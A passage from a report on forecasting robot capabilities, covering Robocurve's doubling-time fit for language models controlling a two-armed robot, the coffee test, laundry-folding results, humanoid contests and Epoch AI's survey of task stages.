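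A wider range is practical if the tasks stay under about an hour. Suppose a laboratory chooses five tasks at each of twelve lengths, starting at 2 seconds and doubling up to 68 minutes, and runs eight trials of each task. At human speed, the 480 trials would take 91 hours of robot time, plus time for resets between trials. The five longest tasks would account for half of the 91 hours. A robot that works at a third of human speed would need about 270 hours.

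The number of tasks affects the precision of a horizon estimate more than the number of trials per task. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third, so repeating a task often adds little information. If each task counted as a single success or failure, 60 tasks would locate a mid-range horizon to within a factor of about 2.2 either way, close to METR's usual error in software. Running 240 tasks twice each would take the same robot time as running 60 tasks eight times each and would roughly halve the error on a logarithmic scale, but it would require designing and setting up four times as many tasks.

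Nguyen and Fithian's approach would also let researchers compare several measures of difficulty before choosing one. They would estimate each task's difficulty from the results of many policies, then check which of human time, teleoperated time, the tightest gap and the number of contacts predicts it best. RoboDojo has 100 demonstrations for most of its simulated tasks and scores from dozens of policies, so a first check of teleoperated time would need no new robot trials.

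## Robocurve's 54-day doubling time for robot control

Researchers can fit a METR-style trend without timing people if every system attempts the same tasks on the same robot. Robocurve, a public benefit corporation that tests AI models and robots, did this in 2026 with general-purpose language models. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon et al., 2026) reports that the best score doubled every 53.9 days between July and October. The title alludes to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods that use more computation tend to overtake methods built on human expertise. In robotics, that would mean language models overtaking policies trained specially for robots.

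### Nine models on one robot

Leet and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a two-armed robot called YAM. They took six tasks from RoboDojo: stacking bowls, storing three objects in a safe, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing up bottles. They ran some models at several levels of reasoning effort or on a faster service, which made fifteen configurations. Each configuration had 20 trials of each task, for a total of 1,800 physical trials, as many as Toyota ran.

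A trial goes like this:

1. The model receives the instruction, a description of how to operate the robot, the positions of its arms and grippers, and images from one camera above the table and one on each wrist.
2. The model chooses a target position, angle and gripper opening for each arm, and software works out the joint angles.
3. The software trims any command that would exceed the arms' limits or move them too far at once.
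4. The robot moves, and the model receives new images and chooses again.
5. The trial ends when the model declares the task done, gives up, uses up its 40 actions or causes a hardware fault.

Scores measure how far the robot got through the task. In the safe task, each object placed in the safe earns 25% and closing the lid earns the last 25%. GPT-6 Astra grades each trial from video, giving credit for the highest step the robot reached, even if the robot later undid it. A configuration's score is its average over 120 trials.

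### Scores, speed and cost

Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score, 48.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 at extra-high effort was 0.13 points behind. Most of the score came from trials that got partway through a task. The models usually chose the right next step, and the weaker ones failed mainly because they ran out of actions. GPT-5.6 Sol closed its grippers on nothing in 64% of its grasps, compared with 32% to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Opus 5 missed 33% of the time, but it took an average of 6.7 actions to position a gripper, a sixth of its budget.

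Stacking bowls separated the models most clearly. Five models finished this task in at least 70% of their trials, and the other four in at most 25%. The grippers can't open wide enough to hold a whole bowl, so the robot has to pinch the side. The side is so thin that the gripper's reading is the same after a good pinch as after a miss. The stronger models lifted the bowl to check whether they had it, while the weaker ones often let go of a bowl they were already holding and tried again.

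In 180 trials, the robot stood up one bottle six times and never stood up two. The bottles were so far away that the arms had to stretch nearly straight to reach them, and the setup limited how far a gripper could tilt. A model that did the other five tasks perfectly but failed the bottle task would score about 83%, so the highest score achievable in practice may be well below 100%.

Leet and colleagues also measured how many subtasks each configuration completed per hour and what the model's developer would charge for each one, counting the time and money spent on failures:

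| Configuration | Release | Subtasks per hour | Cost per subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 9 July | 12.4 | $2.36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 2 September | 14.4 | $0.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 4 September | 31.5 | $1.67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort, ultrafast service | 4 September | 54.4 | $4.51 |
| Opus 5.5, high effort | 22 September | 35.5 | $1.22 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort, priority service | 13 October | 7.1 | $0.97 |

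The highest speed rose 4.4-fold in 57 days, but part of that gain came from the ultrafast service. Without that service, GPT-6 Astra was about 2.5 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. The lowest cost fell 6.2-fold in 55 days, but it depends on the prices developers set. Anthropic priced Opus 5.5 at 20% less per token than Opus 5, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*.

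No model was best at everything. Argon had the top score but took over eight minutes per subtask. While reasoning, it sometimes left the arms stretched out for so long that a motor overheated and ended the trial. Leet and colleagues fit a doubling time of 45.4 days to the speed records and a halving time of 23.2 days to the cost records, but they call both fits exploratory because these rest on four and three configurations, respectively.

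### A line through the records

The fit for the scores includes only configurations that beat every configuration released earlier or on the same day. For example, Opus 5.5 at high effort scored 38.2% but is excluded because GPT-6 Astra had scored 42.5% at the same effort 18 days earlier. Leet and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithm of these record scores against release date, as METR does with time horizons.

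To estimate the uncertainty, Robocurve drew 20 scores at random from the 20 trials of each task and configuration, allowing repeats, then picked the record setters again and refitted the line. It repeated this whole process 20,000 times, and the middle 95% of the doubling times ran from 36.1 to 59.5 days. When it left out one record setter at a time, the doubling time stayed between 44.3 and 61.1 days. These ranges account for chance in the trials and the influence of any single record, but they don't show how the doubling time would change with six other tasks.

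Fitting only the records is reasonable for a forecaster who wants to know what the best available model can do, but it handles stalls badly. Argon came out three weeks after Opus 5.5 and barely beat it. Including Argon lengthens the doubling time because it adds a late point with almost no gain. In the 55% of random draws where Argon narrowly missed the record, it dropped out of the fit, and the doubling time centred on about 42 days instead of 53. So a slightly worse result from Argon would have made progress look faster. A chart of the best score at the end of each month would avoid this, because a month without a new record would still count.

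### From 48.4% to the ceiling

At the fitted rate, a score of 48.4% would reach 100% in 53.9 × log₂(100/48.4), or about 56 days. ARC Prize, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, lists Argon's release date as 13 October in its results table. Counting from that date, the trend would reach 100%, the maximum possible score, on 8 December 2026 and exceed it the next day.

Refitting the records in log-odds needs their exact scores, and the paper shows the earlier ones only on a chart. An illustration can start from the fitted rate itself. Over the 96 days from 9 July to 13 October, it multiplies the score by 3.4, so a curve that ends at 48.4% must begin at about 14%. That 14% is an assumed value, not a measured one. The table extends three curves through the same two points:

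| Date | Doubling every 53.9 days | Straight line | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2026 (assumed) | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 13 October 2026 | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| 17 November 2026 | 76% | 61% | 64% |
| 8 December 2026 | 100% | 68% | 72% |
| 11 January 2027 | 154% | 81% | 83% |
| 11 April 2027 | 490% | 113% | 96% |

The log-odds curve rises by 0.018 a day, which doubles the odds every 38 days. It is the only one of the three curves that never passes 100%. A progress score is not a probability, so log-odds are just a convenient way to keep the curve below that limit. The curve also doesn't account for the bottles, and if those stay out of reach, even 96% is too high.

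More seriously, the exponential trend doesn't fit the second half of the period it covers. On 4 September, the record was at least 42.5%, GPT-6 Astra's score at high effort. Doubling every 53.9 days would have taken that to 70% by 13 October, but Argon scored 48.4%. Assuming single-trial scores have a standard deviation of about 35 points, the standard error on each average is about 3 points, so chance can't explain a shortfall of more than 20. Growth from 42.5% to 48.4% in 39 days corresponds to a doubling time of about 208 days. The speed and cost records had also stood since early September. Most of the progress in these four months came in one burst during the summer.

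Playground combines many robot tests into one index and calculates the odds that the leading policy outscores π0 on the same benchmark. Those odds stayed near 20 to 1 from GPT-6 Astra's release in early September until early November, then jumped to 50 to 1 with Claude Fable 5.2 and to 104 to 1 with GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Over two years, the odds doubled about every five months, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks. When progress comes in jumps, a trend fitted to four months depends heavily on whether the period ends just before or after a jump.

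The choice of trend greatly affects forecasts. On RoboDojo-RC, a test with real robots, the best language model finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks. Playground projects that within a year this will rise to about nine in ten at the recent pace, but only to about a quarter at the two-year pace. Both forecasts stay below 100% because Playground extends the odds of success instead of the scores.

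### Reasoning effort

The later models also had more chances to set a record. Leet and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol only at high effort and Opus 5 only at medium, but they tried GPT-6 Astra in four configurations and Opus 5.5 in three. Opus 5.5 scored 10 points higher at extra-high effort than at high. If GPT-5.6 Sol had also gained 10 points from more effort, the starting value in the illustration would be 24% instead of 14%, and the doubling time would be about 95 days. GPT-5.6 Sol might have gained much less, since GPT-6 Astra did not get its best score at extra-high effort.

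*Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test on the same kind of robot, avoids this problem by comparing models at the same effort. It used four of the six tasks, again with 20 trials each. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 33 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Opus 5.5 scored 24 points higher than Opus 5. The improvement between generations is therefore real and large, even if its yearly rate is uncertain.

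### Forty actions

Because of the action limit, the score partly measures how few actions a model needs. Suppose a task has four equal subtasks and a limit of 40 actions. A model that needs 20 actions per subtask gets halfway and scores 50%, while a model that needs 10 scores 100%. With a limit of 80, both would score 100%. Leet and colleagues say that a higher limit would almost certainly raise every model's completion rate, but they defend the limit because a robot that takes twenty minutes to do a task is much less useful than one that does it quickly.

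They also cite an experiment that suggests how much the limit matters. In it, other researchers let language models control YAM arms with direct commands or with Python programs the models wrote. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in at least 80% of trials in seven of eight task setups, though it often took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. On one assembly task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which are among the weaker models in Robocurve's test, succeeded every time, as did GPT-6 Astra. The tasks differ from Robocurve's, but much of the progress Robocurve measured may come from newer models doing in fewer steps what older models could already do slowly.

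*Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) directly varied the command limit in simulated RoboDojo trials of RoboDawn, a system in which a general model controls the robot after seeing one demonstration. RoboDawn's success rate rose from 31.2% with 60 commands to 47.2% with 240. How the model is used can matter even more. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026), researchers had Opus 5.5 develop robot programs in advance and then ran them without the model. The programs succeeded in 92% of physical trials on eight other tasks.

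A forecaster could avoid the ceiling by tracking actions per completed subtask, which can keep falling for longer. Robocurve records every action, so it must already have this number.

### A contestant as grader

GPT-6 Astra graded every trial, including its own. It might favour its own way of doing a task, although it judged from video using fixed lists of subtasks, which leaves less room for preference than grading an essay. The paper does not report how often people would agree with its scores, and automatic judges tend to count unclear images as success.

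A grader can distort a doubling time even if it treats all models alike. If it scored every configuration 5 points too high, the true scores in the illustration would be 9% and 43%, and the doubling time would be about 43 days. If it scored them 5 points too low, the doubling time would be about 65 days. This range is roughly the same as Leet and colleagues' interval, which does not account for grading error.

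### The missing specialised policies

The title predicts that language models will overtake specialised policies, but Leet and colleagues didn't test any specialised policies. Their trend could therefore continue for months without showing which of the two is ahead. GPT-6 Astra already led the simulated RoboDojo leaderboard in September, mostly because it did well on tasks that depend on understanding instructions.

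Another simulated test, RoboColiseum (not the RoboColosseum network of paid operators), compared GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that the four models beat specialised policies at following instructions and understanding space. But all four trailed a specialised policy called Paimon at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. Argon, which led Robocurve's test, came last of the four overall.

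A specialised policy would probably need demonstrations recorded on a YAM before it could be added to Robocurve's test. The limit of 40 actions would also have to change, because such a policy sends many small movements per second. A time limit would work for both specialised policies and language models, but it would count the language models' thinking time and lower their scores.

### Measurements that would test the trend

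Few robot studies are as useful to forecasters as this one, which tests many models from three developers on the same robot and tasks and reports how uncertain its trend is. New results can therefore test the trend directly. For 17 November, when GPT-6.2 Astra came out, the three curves in the illustration predict 76%, 61% and 64%. Running 120 trials on the same six tasks, with a standard error of 3 points, could distinguish the exponential curve's 76% from the other two predictions, but not the straight line's prediction from the log-odds curve's.

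The robotics company XDOF has also tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Ember-0, a set of 16 physical tasks. XDOF runs 30 trials per task on six YAM stations, and people label the results. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), success rose from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The two models came out 74 days apart, which gives a doubling time of 69 days, or a rise of 0.014 a day in log-odds. This is slower than Robocurve's trend but of the same order, and it comes from different tasks and human judges. However, it is based on only two models from one developer. GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, and no model had managed the T-shirt in 143 earlier attempts. XDOF expects Ember-0 to saturate soon.

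Testing older models would show whether the trend began before July. If the score had always doubled every 53.9 days, a model from early April 2026 would score about 4% on Robocurve's test and one from early January about 1%. A score of 10% for either would mean that progress had been slower before the summer. Leet and colleagues needed only three to eight hours to test each additional model on four tasks, so six tasks would take 4.5 to 12 hours at the same pace. The developers would have to keep the old models available. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) has already compared 12 language models on several robot bodies in simulation.

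Robocurve would have to keep its control software unchanged to compare old and new models. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports that a better interface raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate by 14% and cut its token use by 65% without changing the model. If Robocurve adopted a better interface for new models alone, the chart would show the gain as progress in the models.

Testing a few old and new models with limits of 40, 80 and 160 actions would show how much of the gain comes from using fewer actions. If GPT-5.6 Sol caught up with GPT-6 Astra at 160 actions, the trend would mainly reflect speed. Human graders could also re-score a sample of the existing videos without any new robot trials. Having people control the same YAM remotely could show whether anyone can stand up both bottles in that setup, and so what the highest achievable score is.

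## The coffee test, laundry folding and other milestone tasks

Forecasters can avoid trend lines by predicting when a robot will first do a specific task. Such a milestone doesn't require a measurement scale or rerunning old policies, and people outside robotics understand it immediately. The best-known milestone for household robots is making coffee in a stranger's home.

### Wozniak's remark and the tests that followed

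The coffee test originated in 2007, when Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, told a Brazilian technology magazine that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), a blog post from that July, quotes much of the interview. Wozniak argued that people take 10 or 20 years to learn everything the task involves, such as opening a door, finding the kitchen after a wrong turn and recognising a coffee machine, and that nobody can program such things. The post replies that engineers can program skills that people have to learn, as they did with chess.

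J. Storrs Hall turned the remark into a test for a workshop on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). In Hall's version, described in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, the robot starts outside the front door. It knocks, explains why it has come, finds the kitchen and the coffee supplies, makes the coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The householder must have no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots.

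Hall thought a narrow solution would make no economic sense, because programming a robot for everybody's kitchen would cost more than building a coffee machine into it. He concluded that a team would have to build a robot that can learn chores in general. This argument is weaker now that robots learn from recorded demonstrations. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee by remote control to train humanoids. A company that paid for such recordings in enough different kitchens might pass the test with a robot that can't do much else.

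Later versions dropped most of Hall's details. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) quotes a 2012 version by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and colleagues, in which the robot goes into an average American house and works out how to make coffee. According to Assembly Magazine, Wozniak has also challenged inventors to build a robot that can brew a perfect cup in his own house. However, a team could prepare for that one kitchen. In *The robot coffee test*, the fund manager Gunz (2026) uses a stricter version, in which the robot must make coffee in three unfamiliar places without making a mistake.

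| Where the version appears | Place | Time limit | Help | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | home of someone unconnected with the team | none | questions only | not stated |
| MIRI | average American house | none | not stated | not stated |
| Gunz | three unfamiliar places as complex as a home | none | not stated | three, without mistakes |

The number of successes a milestone requires, and the number of attempts it allows, can move its date by years. If a team needs only one success in ten homes, a robot that succeeds in just 6.7% of homes has an even chance of passing. If the robot has to succeed in three homes out of three, it needs a success rate of 79% for the same chance. The second robot's odds of success in each home are about 54 times as high as the first's. If we assume that those odds double every five months, the stricter milestone would come nearly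 two and a half years after the looser one.

### How one forecasting question settles the wording

A forecasting site must settle such points so that someone can decide who was right. A Manifold question on whether a robot will pass the coffee test before 2029 has the longest rules of these versions. The robot must enter an unfamiliar home, avoid obstacles, find the kitchen, identify and operate the equipment, and produce a properly prepared cup of coffee within 20 minutes. Someone must publish a report on the robot's design and performance, including the time it took, and a scientific journal or relevant media outlet must cover the result.

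The time limit is generous. *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that an experienced person needs about seven minutes to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Under the rules, a video alone is not enough. One success in one home appears to be sufficient, since the rules mention no others.

The rules require the robot to move around the home autonomously but don't explicitly forbid a person from steering its arms while it handles the kettle. They don't require the team to publish its failed attempts or let an outsider choose the home. They list grinding beans as an example of operating appliances, so traders could argue over a robot that made instant coffee. A forecaster who thinks a pass is likely has to consider how the question's creator would rule on these cases as well as what robots will be able to do.

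Traders in a small play-money market give a robot a 73% chance of passing the coffee test before 2029. Gunz gives 2034 as the median date in a survey of experts, without naming the survey. The same person could hold both forecasts, because the first is for making one cup of coffee and the second is for making three without a mistake.

### The nearest attempts

Each published attempt has covered part of the test. In January 2024 Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, had its Figure 01 operate a Keurig coffee machine after learning from video demonstrations. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* lists the robot among several systems that have "substantially approached" the coffee test. But Figure 01 had practised with the machine, and Hall's version makes finding the right button harder by using a stranger's kitchen.

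A robot from 2025 came closer to passing the kitchen part of Hall's test. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* describes a system that makes coffee in a busy kitchen and adapts when something unexpected happens. According to *AI-Powered Caffeine Machine*, it is a seven-jointed arm controlled by a language model, and it can open unfamiliar drawers and cope when somebody moves its target. Because it is only an arm, it doesn't attempt the first half of the test, in which the robot arrives at the door and finds its way to the kitchen.

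In the LessWrong post, Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave the instructions and a person carried them out in a flat, which removed the physical difficulty. The model still made three mistakes that it couldn't recover from without human help, so good robot hands would not have been enough for it to pass. That is one such mistake every 2.3 minutes in a seven-minute task. If they come at a constant average rate, the model would complete the whole task without one about 5% of the time. This estimate comes from a single session with a model that is now more than a year old, and newer models may do much better.

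No robot has passed the coffee test, but that is also only weak evidence that robots can't. Nobody offers a large prize for passing it, and a company may prefer to work on laundry, which more customers want.

### Laundry from 2010 to 2026

Laundry folding has a longer record. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains that cloth is difficult because it has no fixed shape and no single correct place to grip, and a slight slip of one finger can make it bunch up or fall.

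In 2010 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had a two-armed robot pick up towels it had never handled, find their corners with its cameras, fold them and stack them. It succeeded in all 50 trials with single towels, but took nearly 25 minutes for each.

Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0 and π0.5, has since worked on folding laundry. Epoch AI reports that the company's robots succeed with 95% of T-shirts and shorts and 75% of harder items such as jeans. They can also fold shirts that are already buttoned. π0.6, the successor policy to π0.5, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. The company has also had a robot fold laundry without training on any recordings of that robot doing so.

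In September 2026, Figure published the largest test in homes. It rented 30 homes near San Francisco and had its humanoid, running a new policy called Helix 2.5, tidy the living room, make the bed and fold towels. Figure had collected no data in these homes, and its training data for the three chores did not include the towels, toys or bedding used in the test. The robot had still practised all three chores elsewhere, as 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* points out.

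To succeed, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, fold the towels completely and place them in a basket, or pull the duvet and pillows into position and leave the bed flat, depending on the task. There was no partial credit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person stepped in for safety. Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, and the evaluation was blind, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A policy with the same design and chore data, but without pretraining on Figure's large collection of human behaviour, succeeded in 9%.

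| Date | Robot or policy | Items | Setting | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Berkeley | towels | laboratory | 50 of 50 | nearly 25 minutes each |
| by 2026 | Physical Intelligence | T-shirts and shorts | company tests | 95% | about 5 times as long as a person for simple items |
| by 2026 | Physical Intelligence | jeans and other harder items | company tests | 75% | at least 10 times as long as a person for jeans |
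| by 2026 | π0.6 | 50 unfamiliar items | a new home | – | – |
| September 2026 | Helix 2.5 | unfamiliar towels, toys and bedding | 30 new homes | 56% for all three chores | over 5 minutes for four towels |

The 56% has a standard error of about 2.4 points if the trials are independent. The true standard error is probably somewhat larger, because each home had about 14 trials and a cramped bedroom, for example, would affect several of them.

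Towel folding has gone further in industrial laundries, where a robot from the French company Gobano reached 99.5% over an 18-hour shift, according to *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026). But no robot can yet reliably do the whole household job, which includes carrying the basket and sorting, hanging, folding and ironing the clothes, according to *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026).

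### Why no curve fits

Success rates at laundry fell from 100% in 2010 to 56% in 2026 because researchers kept choosing harder versions of the job, not because robots became worse at it. At least three things changed over that period.

The garments used in folding tests changed first. A towel is a rectangle with four corners to find, while a T-shirt has sleeves that can be covered by the rest of it. Physical Intelligence's robots take about twenty times as long as a person to fold a T-shirt that starts inside out. Even for one company's policies, the reported success rate could range from 75% to 95% depending on how many pairs of jeans were in the pile.

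The setting matters at least as much. Figure's previous policy, Helix 02, needed data from the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's single-site success rate in 30 homes it had never seen, with half as much data for the chores. A chart of success rates would show the two policies as level, although only the newer one can work in a home without data from it.

What counts as finishing a task can make the largest difference. Physical Intelligence's 95% is per garment, while Figure's 56% is per chore. A robot with a 95% chance on each garment folds a basket of 20 without a failure only 36% of the time. For 20 pairs of jeans at 75% each, the chance is 0.3%. A robot that puts away each toy with 96% reliability clears a floor of 14 toys 56% of the time, the same as Figure's rate. The published percentages therefore don't show whether the two companies' robots are about equally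 reliable at a single item or one is well ahead.

Time per towel is easier to compare. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a demonstration video in which Helix 2.5 took more than five minutes to fold four towels, or more than 75 seconds each. Berkeley's robot needed up to 20 times as long, which means the time halved roughly every four years over sixteen years. But this estimate uses only two data points, from different robots and different starting piles, and one comes from a video that Figure chose to publish. Most of the gain may also have come in the last few years, after developers switched to policies trained on demonstrations.

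Tracking progress in laundry folding properly would require a fixed set of clothes that anyone can buy, rules for what counts as folded, and new homes for each round of tests. Each round would test old and new policies on the same clothes.

### Holson's humanoid Olympics

The roboticist Benjie Holson tried to improve on single milestones by proposing a set of fifteen tasks. After the first World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2025, where robots boxed and played football, Holson wrote that people really want a robot that does chores, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World*. He proposed a humanoid Olympics with bronze, silver and gold tasks, and demonstrated them himself. The tasks included opening a door with a round knob, folding an inside-out T-shirt, using a dog-poop bag, cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand and unlocking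 a door with a key.

Holson meant the list partly as a prediction. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he expected robots to complete some bronze tasks within a month or two, silver and gold ones over the following six months, and the hardest after a year or a year and a half. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months. Another company, Sunday Robotics, earned a bronze medal for rolling up matched socks.

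The result did refute Holson's belief that tasks such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter require a sense of force, which was why he had chosen them. Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors. Their policy learns from a wrist camera that shows how the rubber fingertips and the object deform. One success is enough to show that a task doesn't require force sensors. Holson now thinks useful home robots are at least six years away, down from at least fifteen.

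The medals are much weaker evidence of reliability. Epoch AI gives an average success rate of about 52% across Physical Intelligence's Olympic tasks. If that average applies to the eleven completed tasks and the outcomes are independent, the robot would complete all eleven in a row less than once in a thousand tries. Holson warns that the robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock. He estimates that each step towards handling more situations takes about ten times as much data.

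The three months don't measure how fast robots improved either. For most of the tasks, Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of recordings and trained on them. The underlying policy may have been good enough to learn these tasks before Holson published the list. If so, the three months mostly measure how long the company took to decide to try the tasks, record the data, train the policy and film the results. If no company had noticed the list, the tasks would have looked much harder.

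A plot of the share of the fifteen tasks completed over time would jump from zero to 73% in a single step, because one company did nearly all of the tasks together. Holson has since released a harder list, so the count has started again with different tasks.

### The World Humanoid Robot Games of August 2026

Contests avoid some of these problems because every team attempts the same task in front of judges, and failures are public. The second World Humanoid Robot Games, in Beijing, had 666 teams and 51 events, up from 26 events a year earlier. Zhang (2026) reports in *China Focus*, for the news agency Xinhua, that 21 of the events were set in workplaces such as factories, hotels, homes and warehouses.

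In the hotel event, more than ten teams had 30 minutes to move luggage of different sizes, restock guest rooms and make beds. Judges looked at how many tasks each robot completed, whether it hit anything and how smoothly it worked. In the restaurant, robots had to set a microwave timer to five minutes and lost points if they were more than a minute off. They also lost points for spilling too much of a drink. A separate contest for robot hands had eight tasks, including picking up beans with tweezers and connecting flexible cables.

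In the workplace events, the organisers gave a robot under remote control half the points of an autonomous one. That is a reasonable way to rank teams when full autonomy is still difficult, but it makes the scores hard to interpret. A robot that completes every task under remote control gets the same score as an autonomous robot that completes half of them. If most teams moved from the first case to the second next year, the average score would stay the same even though the robots had become far more independent.

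An official from Beijing's economy bureau told Xinhua that performance at the games is evidence of commercial viability. A single 30-minute session is too little to support that claim. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, said that success rates can approach 100% in controlled settings but may fall sharply when the object or the surroundings change. Wang's proposed milestone is a robot that completes about 80% of everyday tasks in an unfamiliar place from simple spoken or written instructions. Wang expects this within two to ten years. Whether a robot reaches 80% would depend on who draws up the list of everyday tasks.

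The workplace events give forecasters a starting point but not yet a trend. If the organisers repeat the hotel event in 2027 with the same luggage, beds and rules, and publish completed tasks separately from the autonomy factor, forecasters will have two comparable results. RoboCup@Home, a contest for domestic robots, has a longer history. Its organisers have used statistical procedures since 2006 to "track and steer" progress, as Iocchi and van der Zant put it. Steering can conflict with tracking, because it means changing the tests towards whatever robots can't yet do.

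### What a video can show

The public usually sees a milestone on video, and a video needs only one successful trial. The policy that succeeded in 9% of Figure's trials would have had about a 90% chance of at least one success in 25 attempts. Figure could have published a video of that success, and viewers could not have distinguished it from a success by Helix 2.5.

A long, uncut video is much stronger evidence of reliability than a short clip. A success in one randomly chosen trial is about six times as likely from the 56% policy as from the 9% one, and an unedited run of five successes, also chosen at random, is more than 9,000 times as likely. This is why Figure's earlier one-hour uncut recording of a robot sorting parcels was better evidence than the usual montage.

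Figure also posted a long video of Helix 2.5, which its chief executive, Adcock (2026), described as four hours of work in the 30 homes. The video probably leaves out many trials. If the average success took only a minute and a half, the time that 智东西 gives for tidying a room, the 237 successes alone would fill almost six hours. The count of 237 out of 420 is therefore more informative than the footage, though outsiders have to trust Figure's count.

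Viewers also need to know whether a person is controlling the robot. DeGeurin notes that a home robot called Neo attempts laundry and other chores while a person in a virtual-reality headset steers it. Playback speed can mislead too. Epoch AI found that companies often show bedroom tidying at up to ten times normal speed, and that varying speeds in one earphone demonstration made it hard to tell how slow the robot was. But videos can reveal weaknesses that a success rate would not show. In one video, a humanoid watering plants gets water on the leaves and the floor.

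People sometimes use product videos as evidence in forecasts. In the comments on Manifold's coffee market, one user cited a newly released video as a sign that a robot would pass the coffee test in 2026. In a follow-up, a user complained that the company was still gathering training data in its first customers' homes.

### Writing a milestone that measures something

Vague forecasts about robots have a poor record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects many that were too early. A Wall Street analyst said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020. It isn't clear how to score the second prediction, since a robot vacuum cleaner might count. The best reason to use milestones such as "a robot makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen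 within 20 minutes" is that they are much harder to reinterpret afterwards.

The main weakness of milestone tasks for measuring trends is that each yields only one date, set by the luckiest or best-prepared attempt anywhere. That date doesn't show how fast robots were improving beforehand or how reliable they were at the time. A company that wants publicity can also reach the milestone earlier by training a robot for that one task.

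Requiring repeated success would fix part of this. Suppose an outsider picks ten homes, the team gets one attempt in each, and the robot passes if it makes coffee in at least eight. A robot with a true success rate of 50% would pass about 5% of the time, while one with a true success rate of 90% would pass about 93% of the time. A robot that passed would therefore probably be fairly reliable, whereas one that passed under the single-success rule might have failed in nine homes out of ten. At 20 minutes per home, the test would take less than three and a half hours of robot time, plus travel.

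The organisers should publish the number of homes where the robot succeeds, even when it fails the overall test. A rise from three homes in 2027 to seven in 2028 would be a rough measure of improvement before any robot passes, provided that somebody else chooses new homes each year and every team has to register its attempt beforehand. With only ten homes, though, seven successes would give a 95% interval of about 40% to 89% for the true success rate.

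## Epoch AI's survey and what deployment figures show

Epoch AI's 2026 survey of robot abilities places each task at one of five stages, whereas a milestone task is either done or not done. The top two stages require robots that do real work outside the laboratory. Figures from this work, such as the number of robots in use or boxes moved, are the other main source for forecasts.

### Fourteen tasks and five stages

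The survey covers five industrial tasks, six household tasks and three navigation tasks. For each one, Epoch AI looked at the best robot of any shape that works without human control. It assessed four things: reliability, speed compared with a person, cost and operating limits, and transfer to new places and objects. It then chose a stage:

| Stage | What it requires | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | fragments of the task | assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
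| Significant limits in lab | individual skills under severe constraints | connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | most of the skills, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | real use in a limited area or role | carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
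| Production deployment | commercial use with proven economic value | picking items of varied weight and fragility, working under water |

Navigation rates highest because small errors matter less. A robot that is 10 centimetres off can still cross a room, but it would miss a glass it was reaching for.

Some task definitions are precise enough for another team to reuse. In the furniture task, for example, the robot must build a piece comparable to IKEA's NORDKISA dressing table in at most four times as long as a person takes, without training on that model. The ratings require more judgement. No single robot had shown every skill needed to carry a person through a large building, but Epoch AI rated that task as a pilot because several robots covered most of the skills in airports and hospitals. No single robot could do all the parts of cleaning a kitchen either, yet Epoch AI rated that task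 two stages lower.

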